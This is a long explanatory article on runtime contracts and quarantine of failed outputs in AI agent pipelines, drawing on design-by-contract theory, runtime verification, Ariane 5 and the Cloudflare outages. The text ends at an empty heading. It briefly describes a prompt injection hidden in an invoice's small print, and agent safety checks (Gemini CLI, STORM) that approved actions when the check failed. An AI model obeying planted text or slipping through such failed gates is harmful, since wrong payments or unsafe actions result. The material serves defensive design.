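# Runtime contracts and the quarantine of failed outputs in AI agent pipelines

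## What runtime contracts are and what can be done with an output that fails one

An AI agent pipeline is a chain of components in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. A component is often a call to a large language model, but it can also be an agent, a software tool or a sensor unit. The program or person that uses a component's output next is its consumer. A runtime contract is a declared set of conditions on a component's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which a program checks while the pipeline runs. Programmers have written such contracts for ordinary software for decades. Language models break them more often and less predictably than ordinary code does, so a pipeline built on models needs rules for what happens after a failed check.

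### A contract for one invoice

Suppose a company receives invoices as PDF files. A model reads each file and returns a record of its contents. A second component, the matcher, finds the purchase order that the record belongs to. A payment tool then sends the money, and no person looks at the record along the way. The caller's side of the contract is short: the program that calls the model must supply one complete, readable invoice. The output must meet four conditions (the example ignores tax):

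- It parses as a record with a vendor number, an invoice number, an order number, a currency, a total and at least one line item, and every amount is a decimal number.
- The currency is the euro, the US dollar or the pound sterling.
- The line items add up to the total, to the cent.
- The vendor number exists in the company's vendor register.

Electronic invoicing already uses conditions like these. OpenPeppol's invoice specification, which follows the European standard EN 16931, includes a rule, *IBR-CO-10*, that requires the stated sum of the line amounts to equal their actual sum.

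The first condition on the list is a form check, which tests whether an output parses and has the right types. The sum and the vendor number need meaning checks, which test whether an output is correct or permitted. The currency check falls between the two, since a schema (a formal description of a record's layout) can include a list of allowed values. Model providers now enforce much of the form. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) describes replies as guaranteed to follow a given schema, and recommends them for data extraction and for passing one agent's output to another. But a schema of this kind cannot add up line items or look up a vendor.

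### Hoare's triples and Meyer's contracts

The practice of attaching conditions to the start and end of a program goes back at least to R. W. Floyd's 1967 work on flowcharts. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) applied Floyd's approach to program texts and introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Current papers usually write {P} C {Q}, where C is the command and Q is the condition on its result. In the invoice example, P is "the file holds one complete, readable invoice", C is the extraction, and Q is the list of four conditions.

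A triple does not guarantee that the program finishes. Hoare gives the example of a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proves that the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. If y is zero, the subtraction never ends, but the triple is still true because it only describes the results of runs that end. A payment pipeline therefore needs a time limit as well as a postcondition.

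Hoare also gave a rule for chaining steps. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, and P is true before C₁ and then C₂ run, Q is true afterwards. Each step must therefore guarantee at least what the next step requires. The matcher requires a vendor number that exists. If the extraction step's contract guaranteed only a record that parses, both components could meet their own contracts and the pipeline could still pay the wrong company.

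Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, treated these conditions as a contract between a caller and the routine it calls. His example is a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the client fails to meet any of these terms. In software, the caller must meet the precondition, and the routine must then meet the postcondition. Meyer added the invariant, a property that every object of a class must have from its creation onwards and that every public operation must preserve. An invariant for the company's payment ledger might be that no two payments carry the same vendor number and invoice number.

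The scheme is meant to give each violation an owner. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, so if the calling program sends half a PDF, the contract requires nothing of the extraction step. A broken postcondition is a bug in the supplier. Eiffel Software, the company behind Meyer's programming language Eiffel, assigns broken invariants to the supplier too. Meyer also wanted each condition to have exactly one owner, and told programmers not to test a precondition again inside the routine. He thought that adding redundant checks "just in case" made software more complex and so less reliable.

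### Why the program around a model must check its reply

Meyer's division of labour assumes that code fixes the supplier's behaviour, so someone can find a bug and remove it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that for a call to a language model the postcondition "never holds by construction". The model's behaviour varies from run to run, text in the input can steer it, and testing only samples it, which is not enough to establish it. For example, an invoice containing "report the total as 9,000" in small print could change the output without any change to the code. The postcondition holds only where the harness, the ordinary program around the model, checks it.

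Eiffel Software's tutorial on design by contract restricts contracts to relations between two software modules and excludes erroneous user input. Gotshalks (2009), in lecture slides on the method, calls it "wishful thinking" to make a numeric keypress the precondition of an input routine, because nobody can guarantee which key a person will press. An input subsystem has to turn unreliable messages from outside into reliable ones, and contracts apply to the modules behind it. A model's reply is unreliable in the same way, so the model can honour the postcondition only together with a gate, a check between two components that decides whether an output may pass. If a record with an unknown vendor number reaches the matcher, the bug is therefore in the gate.

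Eiffel Software suggests that developers usually turn off contract checks, or keep only the precondition checks, in the released version of a program, because a correct program never violates its contracts. Debugging cannot ensure that a model call will never violate its contract, so the checks on model calls have to stay on after release.

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) keeps the triple but adds a probability of success, estimated as the share of N runs in which every condition passes. To simplify, the method groups the conditions and multiplies the groups' success rates as though they were independent. For invoices they would not be, because one bad scan can spoil both the vendor number and the sum. The product is then lower than the true rate.

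### What a monitor can settle

So far the contract covers one record at a time. Other requirements concern the order of events, such as matching an invoice before paying it, and the pipeline needs a runtime monitor to check them. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The trace is the sequence of states or actions up to that point: file received, record returned, order matched, payment sent.

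Because the system is still running, "satisfied" and "violated" are not enough. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, introduced a third value, inconclusive. The verdict is "violated" when no possible continuation of the trace would meet the requirement and "satisfied" when every continuation would. In all other cases it is "not yet known". Some requirements can leave that state in one direction only, and some can never leave it:

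| Requirement | Can a finite trace show a violation? | Can a finite trace show satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment ever goes to a vendor outside the register | Yes, at the first such payment | No, while payments continue |
| Invoice 1040 eventually gets a payment or a rejection | No | Yes, when either happens |
| Invoice 1040 gets a matching order before any payment | Yes, if the payment comes first | Yes, if the match comes first |
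| Every invoice eventually gets a payment or a rejection | No | No |

The ban on unregistered vendors is a safety property, which *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines as one whose violations can be seen in a finite prefix of the trace. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a monitor for a safety property can report only a violation or an inconclusive verdict. For a co-safety property, such as the requirement that invoice 1040 eventually be settled, the monitor can report only satisfaction or an inconclusive verdict.

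The last row follows a pattern that Leucker and Schallhart discuss, in which every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. Such a rule can never be proved violated or satisfied, because an open invoice might still be settled and a new one might always arrive and stay open. If every invoice must instead be settled within thirty days, a violation is visible on day 31. The end of a session can also serve as the deadline. One of several contract languages for agents, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), leaves an unmet obligation open while the agent works and counts it as a failure once the session ends.

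A complete invoice record is easier to check because all four conditions can be decided as soon as it arrives. The third verdict, undecided, is needed only when a reply arrives in pieces, as Google's *Structured outputs* documentation allows. The checker can then report a forbidden currency partway through the record, but it can't decide the condition on the sum until the last line item arrives.

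Some uncertainties remain however long a monitor waits. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes systems that a monitor can observe only in part. In one of them, faulty and faultless runs produce the same observations, so no observer can detect the fault. A gate that checks the record but not the PDF also cannot detect some errors. If an invoice has a single line of 1,250 euros and the model returns 1,520 for both the line and the total, the record is consistent, the vendor exists and all four conditions hold, even though the amount is wrong.

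### Failed outputs, failed checks and missed errors

Three events at a gate need different handling, and programs often confuse them.

When an output fails its check, the pipeline gets a verdict and the name of the condition that failed. For example, an invoice may fail the condition that its total equals the sum of its line items, because the items add up to 800 euros and the total is 880.

When the check itself crashes or times out, for example because the vendor register is offline, there is no verdict on the output. This differs from "not yet known", which later events may resolve, because someone has to run the check again. A pipeline fails closed if it withholds the output in the meantime, and fails open if it continues without the check. Weng and colleagues found an unintended case of failing open in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Its optional policy check asked a model whether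 a proposed action was allowed, and returned an approval if the model's answer was empty, did not parse or never arrived. Two later guards would have blocked the action on an error, but neither did, because the check had already turned the error into an ordinary approval. Treating a crashed check as a failed one can also do harm. If the harness reports a register outage to the extraction model as "unknown vendor", the model may replace a correct vendor number with a wrong one.

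When a check passes a bad output, nothing signals the error. Sometimes the check is badly written. The same study describes STORM, an agent that researches and writes articles. STORM asked a model whether a topic was appropriate, requested "Yes." or "No.", and tested only whether the reply began with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counted as approval. In other cases the check works as designed but its condition is too weak, as with the invoice for 1,250 euros that the model read as 1,520. Rules for handling failures don't help with that invoice, because the output passed the check. A stronger condition, such as one that compares the total with the purchase order, might catch the error.

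A gate with stronger conditions can also reject good outputs. Three instalments of 33.33 euros on an invoice for 100.00 break the sum condition by one cent, though there may be no mistake in either the vendor's invoice or the model's output. Leoveanu-Condrei warns that badly specified contracts can make a system brittle in this way.

### The possible responses

Meyer allowed a routine three reactions when its strategy fails. It can restore its data to a consistent state and try again, with an alternative strategy if it has one. Otherwise, it can restore the data, give up and report failure to its caller, which he called "organized panic". In his example, a routine asks a user for a whole number up to five times and then fails. The third reaction, for rare cases in which the alarm was false, is to continue. He objected to a textbook square-root routine that, when given a negative number, printed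 a message and returned to its caller normally. Eiffel Software calls returning normally after missing a contract "the worst possible way to handle an exception".

A typed failure is an explicit result that the step receiving it cannot mistake for an ordinary value. If a failed extraction returned a total of 0.00 instead, a payment tool could pay nothing and close the invoice.

A pipeline with models and people in it has more choices than Meyer's routine. It can stop or retry the same request. It can repair the output, in code or by returning it to the model with an error message. It can substitute another result. Meyer cites Randell's recovery blocks, which restore the initial state and run an alternate implementation. It can quarantine the output, holding it where no consumer can act on it until someone repairs, releases or discards it. It can also pass the output on with a warning, or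 ask a person.

Real systems combine these responses. Leoveanu-Condrei's contract layer checks types first, then meaning. If a check fails, it retries with the accumulated error messages in the new prompt, up to a set number of attempts. If those fail, it returns either the raw output or a safe default of the right type, though it is hard to think of a safe default for an invoice total.

The table applies the seven responses to two invoices. The model's reply for invoice 1041 breaks off in the middle of the third line item and does not parse. The record for invoice 1042 parses, with line items of 400, 250 and 150 euros and a total of 880.

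| Response | Invoice 1041: does not parse | Invoice 1042: lines sum to 800, total is 880 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds up every other invoice because of one broken reply | The same, and sensible only if many invoices start to fail together |
| Retry | Cheap, and likely to work with a larger output limit | Helps if the model misread a figure, but not if the vendor made the mistake |
| Repair | Closing the brackets gives a valid record that lacks the remaining lines | Overwriting the total with 800 satisfies the check and hides the discrepancy |
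| Substitute | Another model or a conventional parser reads the file | The amount on the purchase order replaces the total, though the vendor may have billed for something else |
| Quarantine | Keeps a fragment of little value; the PDF matters more | Keeps the record and the PDF together while other invoices go ahead |
| Pass with a warning | Useless, since the matcher cannot read a fragment | The tool pays 880 unless its code acts on the warning |
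| Ask a person | Someone types in the invoice | Someone compares the record with the PDF and, if necessary, calls the vendor |

For invoice 1041, the sensible order is a small number of retries, then a different reader, then quarantine, because the failure is in the reply and gives almost no information about the invoice. The one risk is in repairing the reply by closing its brackets. This corrects the form but may leave the meaning wrong, so any repaired record has to go through all four conditions again.

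Invoice 1042 is harder because the failed condition does not identify the cause. The model may have misread the total or missed an 80-euro line, or the vendor may have added wrongly. In the last case, the model copied the invoice correctly and the error was in the input. Xiao and colleagues' contracts make this distinction by separating failed assumptions about the environment from violations by the agent. One retry is worthwhile here, mostly for evidence about the cause. If the second reading gives a total of 800, the model probably misread it the first time. If it gives 880 again, the PDF may contain that figure, or the model may have repeated its mistake. Telling the model to make the figures match is worse than leaving them alone, since it can comply by changing either one. The remaining option is to quarantine the output and have a person check it against the PDF, provided that a late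 payment costs less than a wrong one.

A warning is useful only if the consumer acts on it, and it helps to decide in advance which conditions deserve only a warning. AgID, Italy's digital agency, lists rules for electronic invoices and flags each one "fatal" or "warning". OpenPeppol flags its rule on the sum of the invoice lines as "fatal".

### What a quarantine record needs

Leucker and Schallhart describe an architecture with separate layers for logging events, detecting faults, diagnosing them and reacting. They accept that after a fatal error the system may only be able to store detailed diagnosis information for later treatment. They do not specify what that information should include, but the invoice example suggests what someone would need to deal with invoice 1042 a day later.

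- The output, exactly as the model returned it and before any repair.
- The failed condition, with the values that broke it: line items 800.00, total 880.00. Eiffel does part of this by displaying the label of the violated clause. If the check never finished, the record has to give that as the reason instead.
- The source: the PDF, the prompt, the model and its version, and the time of the call.
- Everything that other components have already made from the output. Weng and colleagues found that 57% of model outputs in the agents they studied feed two or more kinds of consumer, for example a tool call that the program runs and also stores in the conversation for the next model call. If the record for invoice 1042 entered such a conversation before the gate ran, holding back the record alone leaves the 880 euros in the next prompt.
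- The person or role that may release it. For an invoice this should be someone with access to the PDF and the authority to approve the payment, which rules out the model that produced the record.

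## Ariane 5, where an error message was read as flight data

A disputed invoice can sit in quarantine for a day, but a rocket in flight needs a new reading of its attitude (the direction it points) many times a second. On 4 June 1996, the steering computer of the first Ariane 5, Flight 501, received an error report where it expected an attitude reading. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, with the four Cluster satellites on board.

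### From an oversized number to a broken rocket

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the loss from telemetry, wreckage and program code. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, each with gyros, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the launcher's attitude and velocity. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby. They sent data over a shared bus to the on-board computer, which ran the flight program and swivelled the engine nozzles. If the on-board computer detected that the active unit had failed, it switched to the standby.

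Before lift-off, each unit ran an alignment function to find the directions of gravity and north. The function assumes that the launcher is standing still at a known place. In flight, it treats the launcher's motion as sensor error, so its results are meaningless, but it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the rocket would share the same software as its predecessor.

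One result of the alignment function was the horizontal bias, or BH, an indicator of how precise the alignment was. It depended on the launcher's horizontal velocity. The code converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and BH exceeded the limit. Counting from the command to ignite the main engine:

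- At 36.7 seconds, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the standby unit and the unit shut down.
- About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way, and the on-board computer had nothing to switch to.
- The active unit had put a diagnostic bit pattern on the bus. The on-board computer processed it as flight data, calculated a large attitude error that did not exist, and swivelled the nozzles to their limits to correct it.
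- At 39 seconds the launcher was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to break up, which set off its self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have ended on schedule about ten seconds after the units failed.

The developers had known that such conversions could fail. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left BH and two others unprotected to keep the unit's computer within its target of 80% of capacity, and reasoned that all three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had tested this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

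### A broken assumption and a misread failure report

Two things went wrong, and they need different remedies. The inertial unit relied on an assumption about horizontal velocity that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The on-board computer, which used the unit's output, then could not distinguish a failure report from a measurement.

Judged on its own, the unit behaved much as Meyer's "organized panic" requires, since it gave up and reported failure. Its specification required it to indicate the failure on the bus, store the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The stored details later helped investigators, who had to recover the active unit from swamp and savanna to read its memory because the telemetry link carried failure data only from the first unit to fail.

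The on-board computer's role is less clear. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* quotes an analyst of the code who recalled that the diagnostic message included the location in the software where the error had occurred. If so, the nozzle commands were based partly on a code location. In the newsgroup post *Re: Ariane 5 failure*, Harris (1996) asked why the computer used any data from a unit it seemed to have registered as failed. The public report did not explain this. Harris also thought it was luck that the pattern produced such extreme commands, because a pattern resembling a small attitude error could have steered the rocket over a populated area before anything broke.

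The board made fourteen recommendations, but none explicitly covers separating diagnostic messages from flight data. The omission is understandable, because recognising the message would not have saved this flight. The rocket had no guidance once both units had failed, and the board considered the loss of the mission inevitable from then on. But protecting BH alone would have allowed the same misreading the next time both units failed.

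### Why the second unit gave no protection

A spare unit helps when failures are independent. If a random hardware fault disabled a unit on one flight in a thousand, both units would fail on one flight in a million. The two units on Flight 501 had identical hardware and software and measured the same motion, so whatever made BH overflow in one made it overflow in the other.

Adding more identical units would not have prevented the failure. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) notes that a majority vote can mask f faulty units only if there are more than 2f units in total, and a shared design fault makes every unit faulty at once. Le Lann concludes that engineers must either prove that no such fault exists or use units that differ from each other, for example by adding a simpler backup. Having the same model read invoice 1042 a second time has the same weakness.

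The shutdown followed from the same belief in random faults. If one unit's hardware breaks and the other is healthy, it makes sense to shut down the broken one. On Flight 501, an error in a function that the flight didn't need shut down both units, although their hardware was sound. Neither could be restarted in flight because the attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown, and normal alignment takes most of an hour on a stationary launcher. Shutting down was therefore unsafe in the air, although it might have been safe on the launch pad.

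The board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data and that, where feasible, exceptions should affect only the task that raised them. Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for military aircraft, objected in the draft of a critique discussed below that the first recommendation could obscure the random hardware faults that the original design was meant to catch. That risk is real, but it arises mainly when data is sent without a warning. A unit could keep sending its readings and mark them as doubtful. The on-board computer could then use the other unit if it was healthy, and the doubtful readings if it was not.

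### Would a written precondition have saved the flight?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss a "reuse specification error". They argued that the code should have stated the limit on BH as a precondition of the conversion routine: horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias. They thought contracts would probably have prevented the crash. Testers could have run the software with the checks on. The checks could also have stayed on in flight, though they doubted there was enough computing power for that. They considered review most important, because a competent team would have compared every call with its precondition and noticed the mismatch.

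Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputed all three routes.

The board's evidence is clearest on the checks in flight. It shows that the inertial unit detected the exception and shut down as specified, while the on-board computer kept running and steered by the diagnostic pattern. Jézéquel and Meyer wrote instead that nothing caught the exception and that it crashed the on-board computers. Their account leaves out the second failure, in which the computer misread the diagnostic message as flight data. Garlington had already told Meyer in a message of 6 January 1997 that the exception had reached a handler, and that the supplier would most likely have sent a failed run-time check to the same one. This seems right, because the specification required a shutdown after any exception, so a violated precondition would have ended the flight just as the overflow did.

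Testing would have helped only with Ariane 5 trajectory data, which the supplier's specification did not contain. With Ariane 4 data, the precondition would have held. The prime contractor did simulate complete flights, but with software models in place of the inertial units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992. The board concluded that including them could have revealed the fault, and simulations run after the accident with the flight's actual trajectory reproduced it. But in such a test, the engineers would have seen both units shut down with or without a precondition.

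Jézéquel and Meyer's case is strongest on review, but Garlington lists five things that had to go right for a review to catch the error: someone had to write the condition correctly, and the reviewers had to have the expertise to judge it, read the code rather than other documents, pick this condition out of all the others, and have data on the Ariane 5 trajectory. Writing the condition correctly was harder than it sounds. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example takes an integer as its input, but the program failed while producing an integer, so the check would have come too late. The example also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too.

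The correct limit also depends on scaling. In an example in Garlington's appendix, a program maps a bias between −25 and 25 onto the full range of a 16-bit integer, so a bias of 20 becomes 26,214. A bias of 30 would become about 39,320 and overflow. If a programmer set Maximum_bias to 32,767, the largest value the integer can hold, a bias of 30 would still pass the precondition.

The board's findings support both sides on this point. The reviewers had no trajectory data, and partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave BH unprotected, which gave a reviewer little reason to reopen the question. But the board also wanted a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device, stating the restrictions that follow from its implementation, and thought this would have exposed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Such a declaration is close to Jézéquel and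 Meyer's precondition, but it goes in the specification rather than the code. That is probably the better place, because the engineers who knew the trajectory worked for a different company and were unlikely to read the supplier's source code.

The board also gives a reason to distrust unwritten proofs. Jézéquel and Meyer defended the missing protection by arguing that programmers need not check for a condition they have proved impossible, which echoes Meyer's earlier advice against redundant checks. But according to the board, nobody had fully analysed what values BH could take after lift-off, even for Ariane 4, which was safe because its trajectory kept BH below the limit.

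The two sides later came closer to agreement. On a web page of reactions to the article, which includes a comment by Dewar, Jézéquel accepted that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting. Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, did not object to clear interface requirements, only to the claim that using Eiffel would have prevented the crash. Meyer still held that contracts would probably have prevented it.

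### Le Lann's case against blaming the software

Le Lann argues that the causes were errors in system engineering, the work of turning the needs of the whole launcher into complete specifications for its parts, and not errors in software. The range of BH follows from the physics of the launcher, which a programmer cannot be expected to know. If a hardware circuit with a 16-bit result had done the same conversion, the rocket would have been lost in the same way. Nobody listed the variables that depended on the launcher's motion, and nobody specified that alignment should end at lift-off. The designers also assumed, without writing it down, that at most one inertial unit would fail and that a failed unit would go silent.

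The assumption about silence matters most for runtime contracts. An ordinary postcondition describes a component's output when it succeeds. The on-board computer also needed a description of what the unit would send when it failed, which Le Lann would have included in the specification.

Much of this agrees with the board's findings, including those on the missing trajectory and the needless alignment. Le Lann is less fair when he complains that the board looked almost exclusively at software engineering, since the board also recommended tests of the complete system and clearer responsibilities among the companies. He also states that BH went to the on-board computer and determined the nozzle commands, but the board describes BH as an indicator of alignment precision, produced by a function that had no purpose after lift-off. If Le Lann were right, the unit could not have just discarded BH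 and kept running.

Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduces the explanation to a single root cause, the failure to specify that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. Switching alignment off would have saved Flight 501, as would protecting BH or using an exception handler that left the rest of the unit running. But switching alignment off would not have corrected the misreading of diagnostic messages, which Le Lann himself had identified in 1996 as a fault that could destroy a later flight.

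### What the failure report and the on-board computer needed

Le Lann proposed giving the on-board computer two separate tasks, one to run the flight program and one to handle error messages, so that a diagnostic pattern could never enter the steering calculation. This would have made the message a typed failure, but without further content it would only have indicated that the computer had no guidance. Harris thought the launcher should have destroyed itself at that point. That would have been safer for people on the ground, but the satellites would still have been lost.

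To save the mission, the message also had to state what had failed. "Alignment result invalid, attitude valid" calls for a different response from "attitude invalid". In the second case the computer would also need the time of the last valid reading, to judge how far to trust it. The location of the error in the code belonged in memory and telemetry, where engineers could use it. The on-board computer then needed a defined response to each case:

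| What has failed | Response of the on-board computer | Available substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment result, in one unit or both | Ignore it and keep steering by the attitude data | None needed |
| The attitude data of one unit | Switch to the other unit | The other unit, if it does not share the fault |
| The attitude data of both units | Continue in a degraded mode for as long as that is safe, then destroy the launcher | The last valid readings, for a short time |

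Flight 501 began as a case of the first row and became a case of the third when the units shut down. Until then a usable substitute existed, because the units were healthy and, in the board's view, could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude. Afterwards the only substitute on board was old readings.

The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the units would no longer shut down their processors when they detected a fault. *Ariane-5*, an article by De Dalmau and Gigou in the agency's bulletin, reported that engineers stopped the alignment function from running in flight and improved the information that described a failure. The programme also set out to catalogue everything that could travel over the bus between the on-board computer and the other equipment, and to examine whether a mission could continue after a double failure.

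If a processor did shut down, the redesigned unit would fail stale, meaning it would keep sending its last valid values. This is much better than steering by an error message, but it works only briefly, because a frozen attitude reading doesn't change as the rocket turns. The reading must also be marked as old, or the on-board computer will mistake it for a current measurement, as it did the error message.

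## The Cloudflare outages of 2025 and the choice between failing open, closed and stale

A bot detector can usually work from an old file, whereas a rocket can use a frozen attitude reading only briefly. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers ended the worst of a three-hour outage by restoring an old file. Cloudflare runs a network of servers between websites and their visitors, and it estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025). Requests pass through its core proxy, a program that applies each website's settings and forwards the traffic. The proxy's Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and websites can block requests by score.

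### A feature file with too many rows

The model reads a feature file, which lists the request traits it uses to make predictions. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces the fault to the database query that generated a new file every five minutes. The query asked for the columns of one table, and those columns became the features. It did not specify the table's database, which had never mattered because the listing covered only a database called "default". At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to roll out a permission change that also made visible the underlying tables, which were in a database called "r0". The query then returned columns from both databases, which filled the file with duplicates.

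To save time, the proxy reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, and the bad file contained more than 200. (Twice 60 is only 120, so the file must have more than doubled, and Prince does not explain the difference.)

The proxy checked the file against the limit, and the check correctly returned an error. But the next piece of code called "unwrap", a function in the Rust programming language that extracts the value from a successful result and crashes if the result is an error. The contract was sound, but nobody had written code to handle a failed check.

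The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Good and bad files therefore alternated for a while, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, adds that servers loaded new files at different times, so some still ran on old files while others crashed. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

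| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic (Prince also gives 11:20) |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, at first in a storage service that depends on the proxy |
| 13:05 | They switch the storage service and the login service to an older version of the proxy, and errors fall |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger, and work on restoring an earlier one |
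| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and test an old one successfully |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Engineers fixed the problem after three hours by manually restoring an earlier file. If the proxy had been built to fail stale, keeping its previous file and reverting to it when the new one failed the check, most visitors would probably have noticed nothing.

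Cloudflare's debugging tools made the outage worse by attaching extra information to every uncaught error, which used so much processor time that responses slowed down. A full diagnostic record is practical for one disputed invoice, but when millions of requests fail for the same reason, one record and a count would be enough. After the good file was back, so many people tried and retried to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard that it was partly unavailable until about 15:30.

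### Two proxies and one bad file

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both received the bad file. FL2 crashed and returned error pages. FL kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away real visitors. Websites on FL that did not use the score were unaffected.

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines a scale from 1, almost certainly automated, to 99, almost certainly human. Zero means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request, but a rule that compares numbers still treats it as a score. One of the sample rules in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* blocks requests with a score below 30, including zero, unless they come from a known good bot. Another blocks a score of exactly 1, and a third challenges scores above 1 and below 30. Both of these let a zero through. Depending on how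 someone had written the inequality, the same missing score could block a website's visitors or admit every bot. None of these rules specifies what should happen when there is no score.

Such a default is also hard to notice. Zeros occur in normal operation, for example when another feature redirects a request before Bot Management can run, so an alarm on every zero would go off constantly. A default inside the normal range would be worse. If FL had used 50, every request would have carried a valid score for a probable human, and no check on a single request could have found the fault. Only statistics across many requests would have revealed it, by showing that all visitors had the same score. A typed failure avoids the problem because the rule cannot compare "no score" with 30, so its writer has to decide what to do when the score is missing.

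*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a related mistake Cloudflare made three months later. A clean-up program meant to fetch the blocks of customers' internet addresses that were waiting for deletion sent the parameter "pending_delete" without a value. The receiving service treated the empty value as a missing parameter and returned every block, and the program started deleting them. About 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, became unreachable through Cloudflare before an engineer stopped the program.

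An invalid response can also keep a fallback from running. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. The AWS customer support site was built to bypass an account-data system whenever that system failed to respond. During the outage the system returned invalid data, so the site never used the bypass and blocked legitimate customers.

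### The login service that kept people out

Cloudflare Access controls who may enter companies' internal applications. From the start of the November outage until 13:05, most people who tried to log in got an error page, and Prince reports that none of them reached the application behind it. People who had already logged in could continue. Access depended on the crashing proxy, so blocking new logins may have been a side effect of the design rather than a decision. It was still the right result, because although a visitor without a bot score is usually harmless, a login service that admits people without verifying who they are fails at its purpose.

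Failing closed hindered some of the people who were trying to fix the problem. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard used the company's own test for human visitors, which failed to load, so customers who were not already logged in could not relax rules that were blocking real visitors. Krebs on Security reports that many customers could not move their websites away from Cloudflare either. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published in December, the company's security systems also kept its own staff from the tools they needed.

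Cloudflare has since built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. This is better than letting staff log in unchecked or locking them out, because a second identity check replaces the first.

### A rule that engineers switched off and code that still expected its result

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare's network failed again, for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of its HTTP traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect websites against a new vulnerability in React, a popular web framework, engineers gradually raised the amount of each request that the firewall inspects from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool did not affect customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off with a killswitch, a mechanism for disabling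 rules that cause problems.

A rule with the action "execute" started the test rules, which formed a separate set. Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The proxy skipped the rule, as intended. The code that later collected the results tried to store the outcome of every "execute" rule in an object, but the skipped rule had no such object. This years-old bug stopped the code with an error, and almost every request to the affected websites failed.

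Only the old proxy had this bug, and FL2 handled the change correctly. In November, FL2 had crashed while the old proxy kept running. Cloudflare comments that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error. That is fair for December, but FL2 was already written in Rust, which has a strong type system, in November. The failed check had returned a typed error, but the code called "unwrap" on it instead of handling it, which caused the crash.

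Quarantine leaves consumers without a component's output, so they need tests with the component absent. These tests should cover a missing result, an empty result, an error and a late result. They should also cover each kind of component, since the killswitch had worked on every kind of rule except the kind involved in the outage. In the invoice pipeline, a program that totals the day's payments has to run while invoice 1042 is in quarantine, and it should report one invoice as missing rather than count it as zero.

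Releasing code gradually does not replace these tests. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google released new code for checking customers' quotas one region at a time. The release caused no problems because no policy yet used the code. Two weeks later, on 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the checker worldwide. Google promised to rebuild the checker to fail open, so that requests continue when a check breaks.

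### The policy of May 2026

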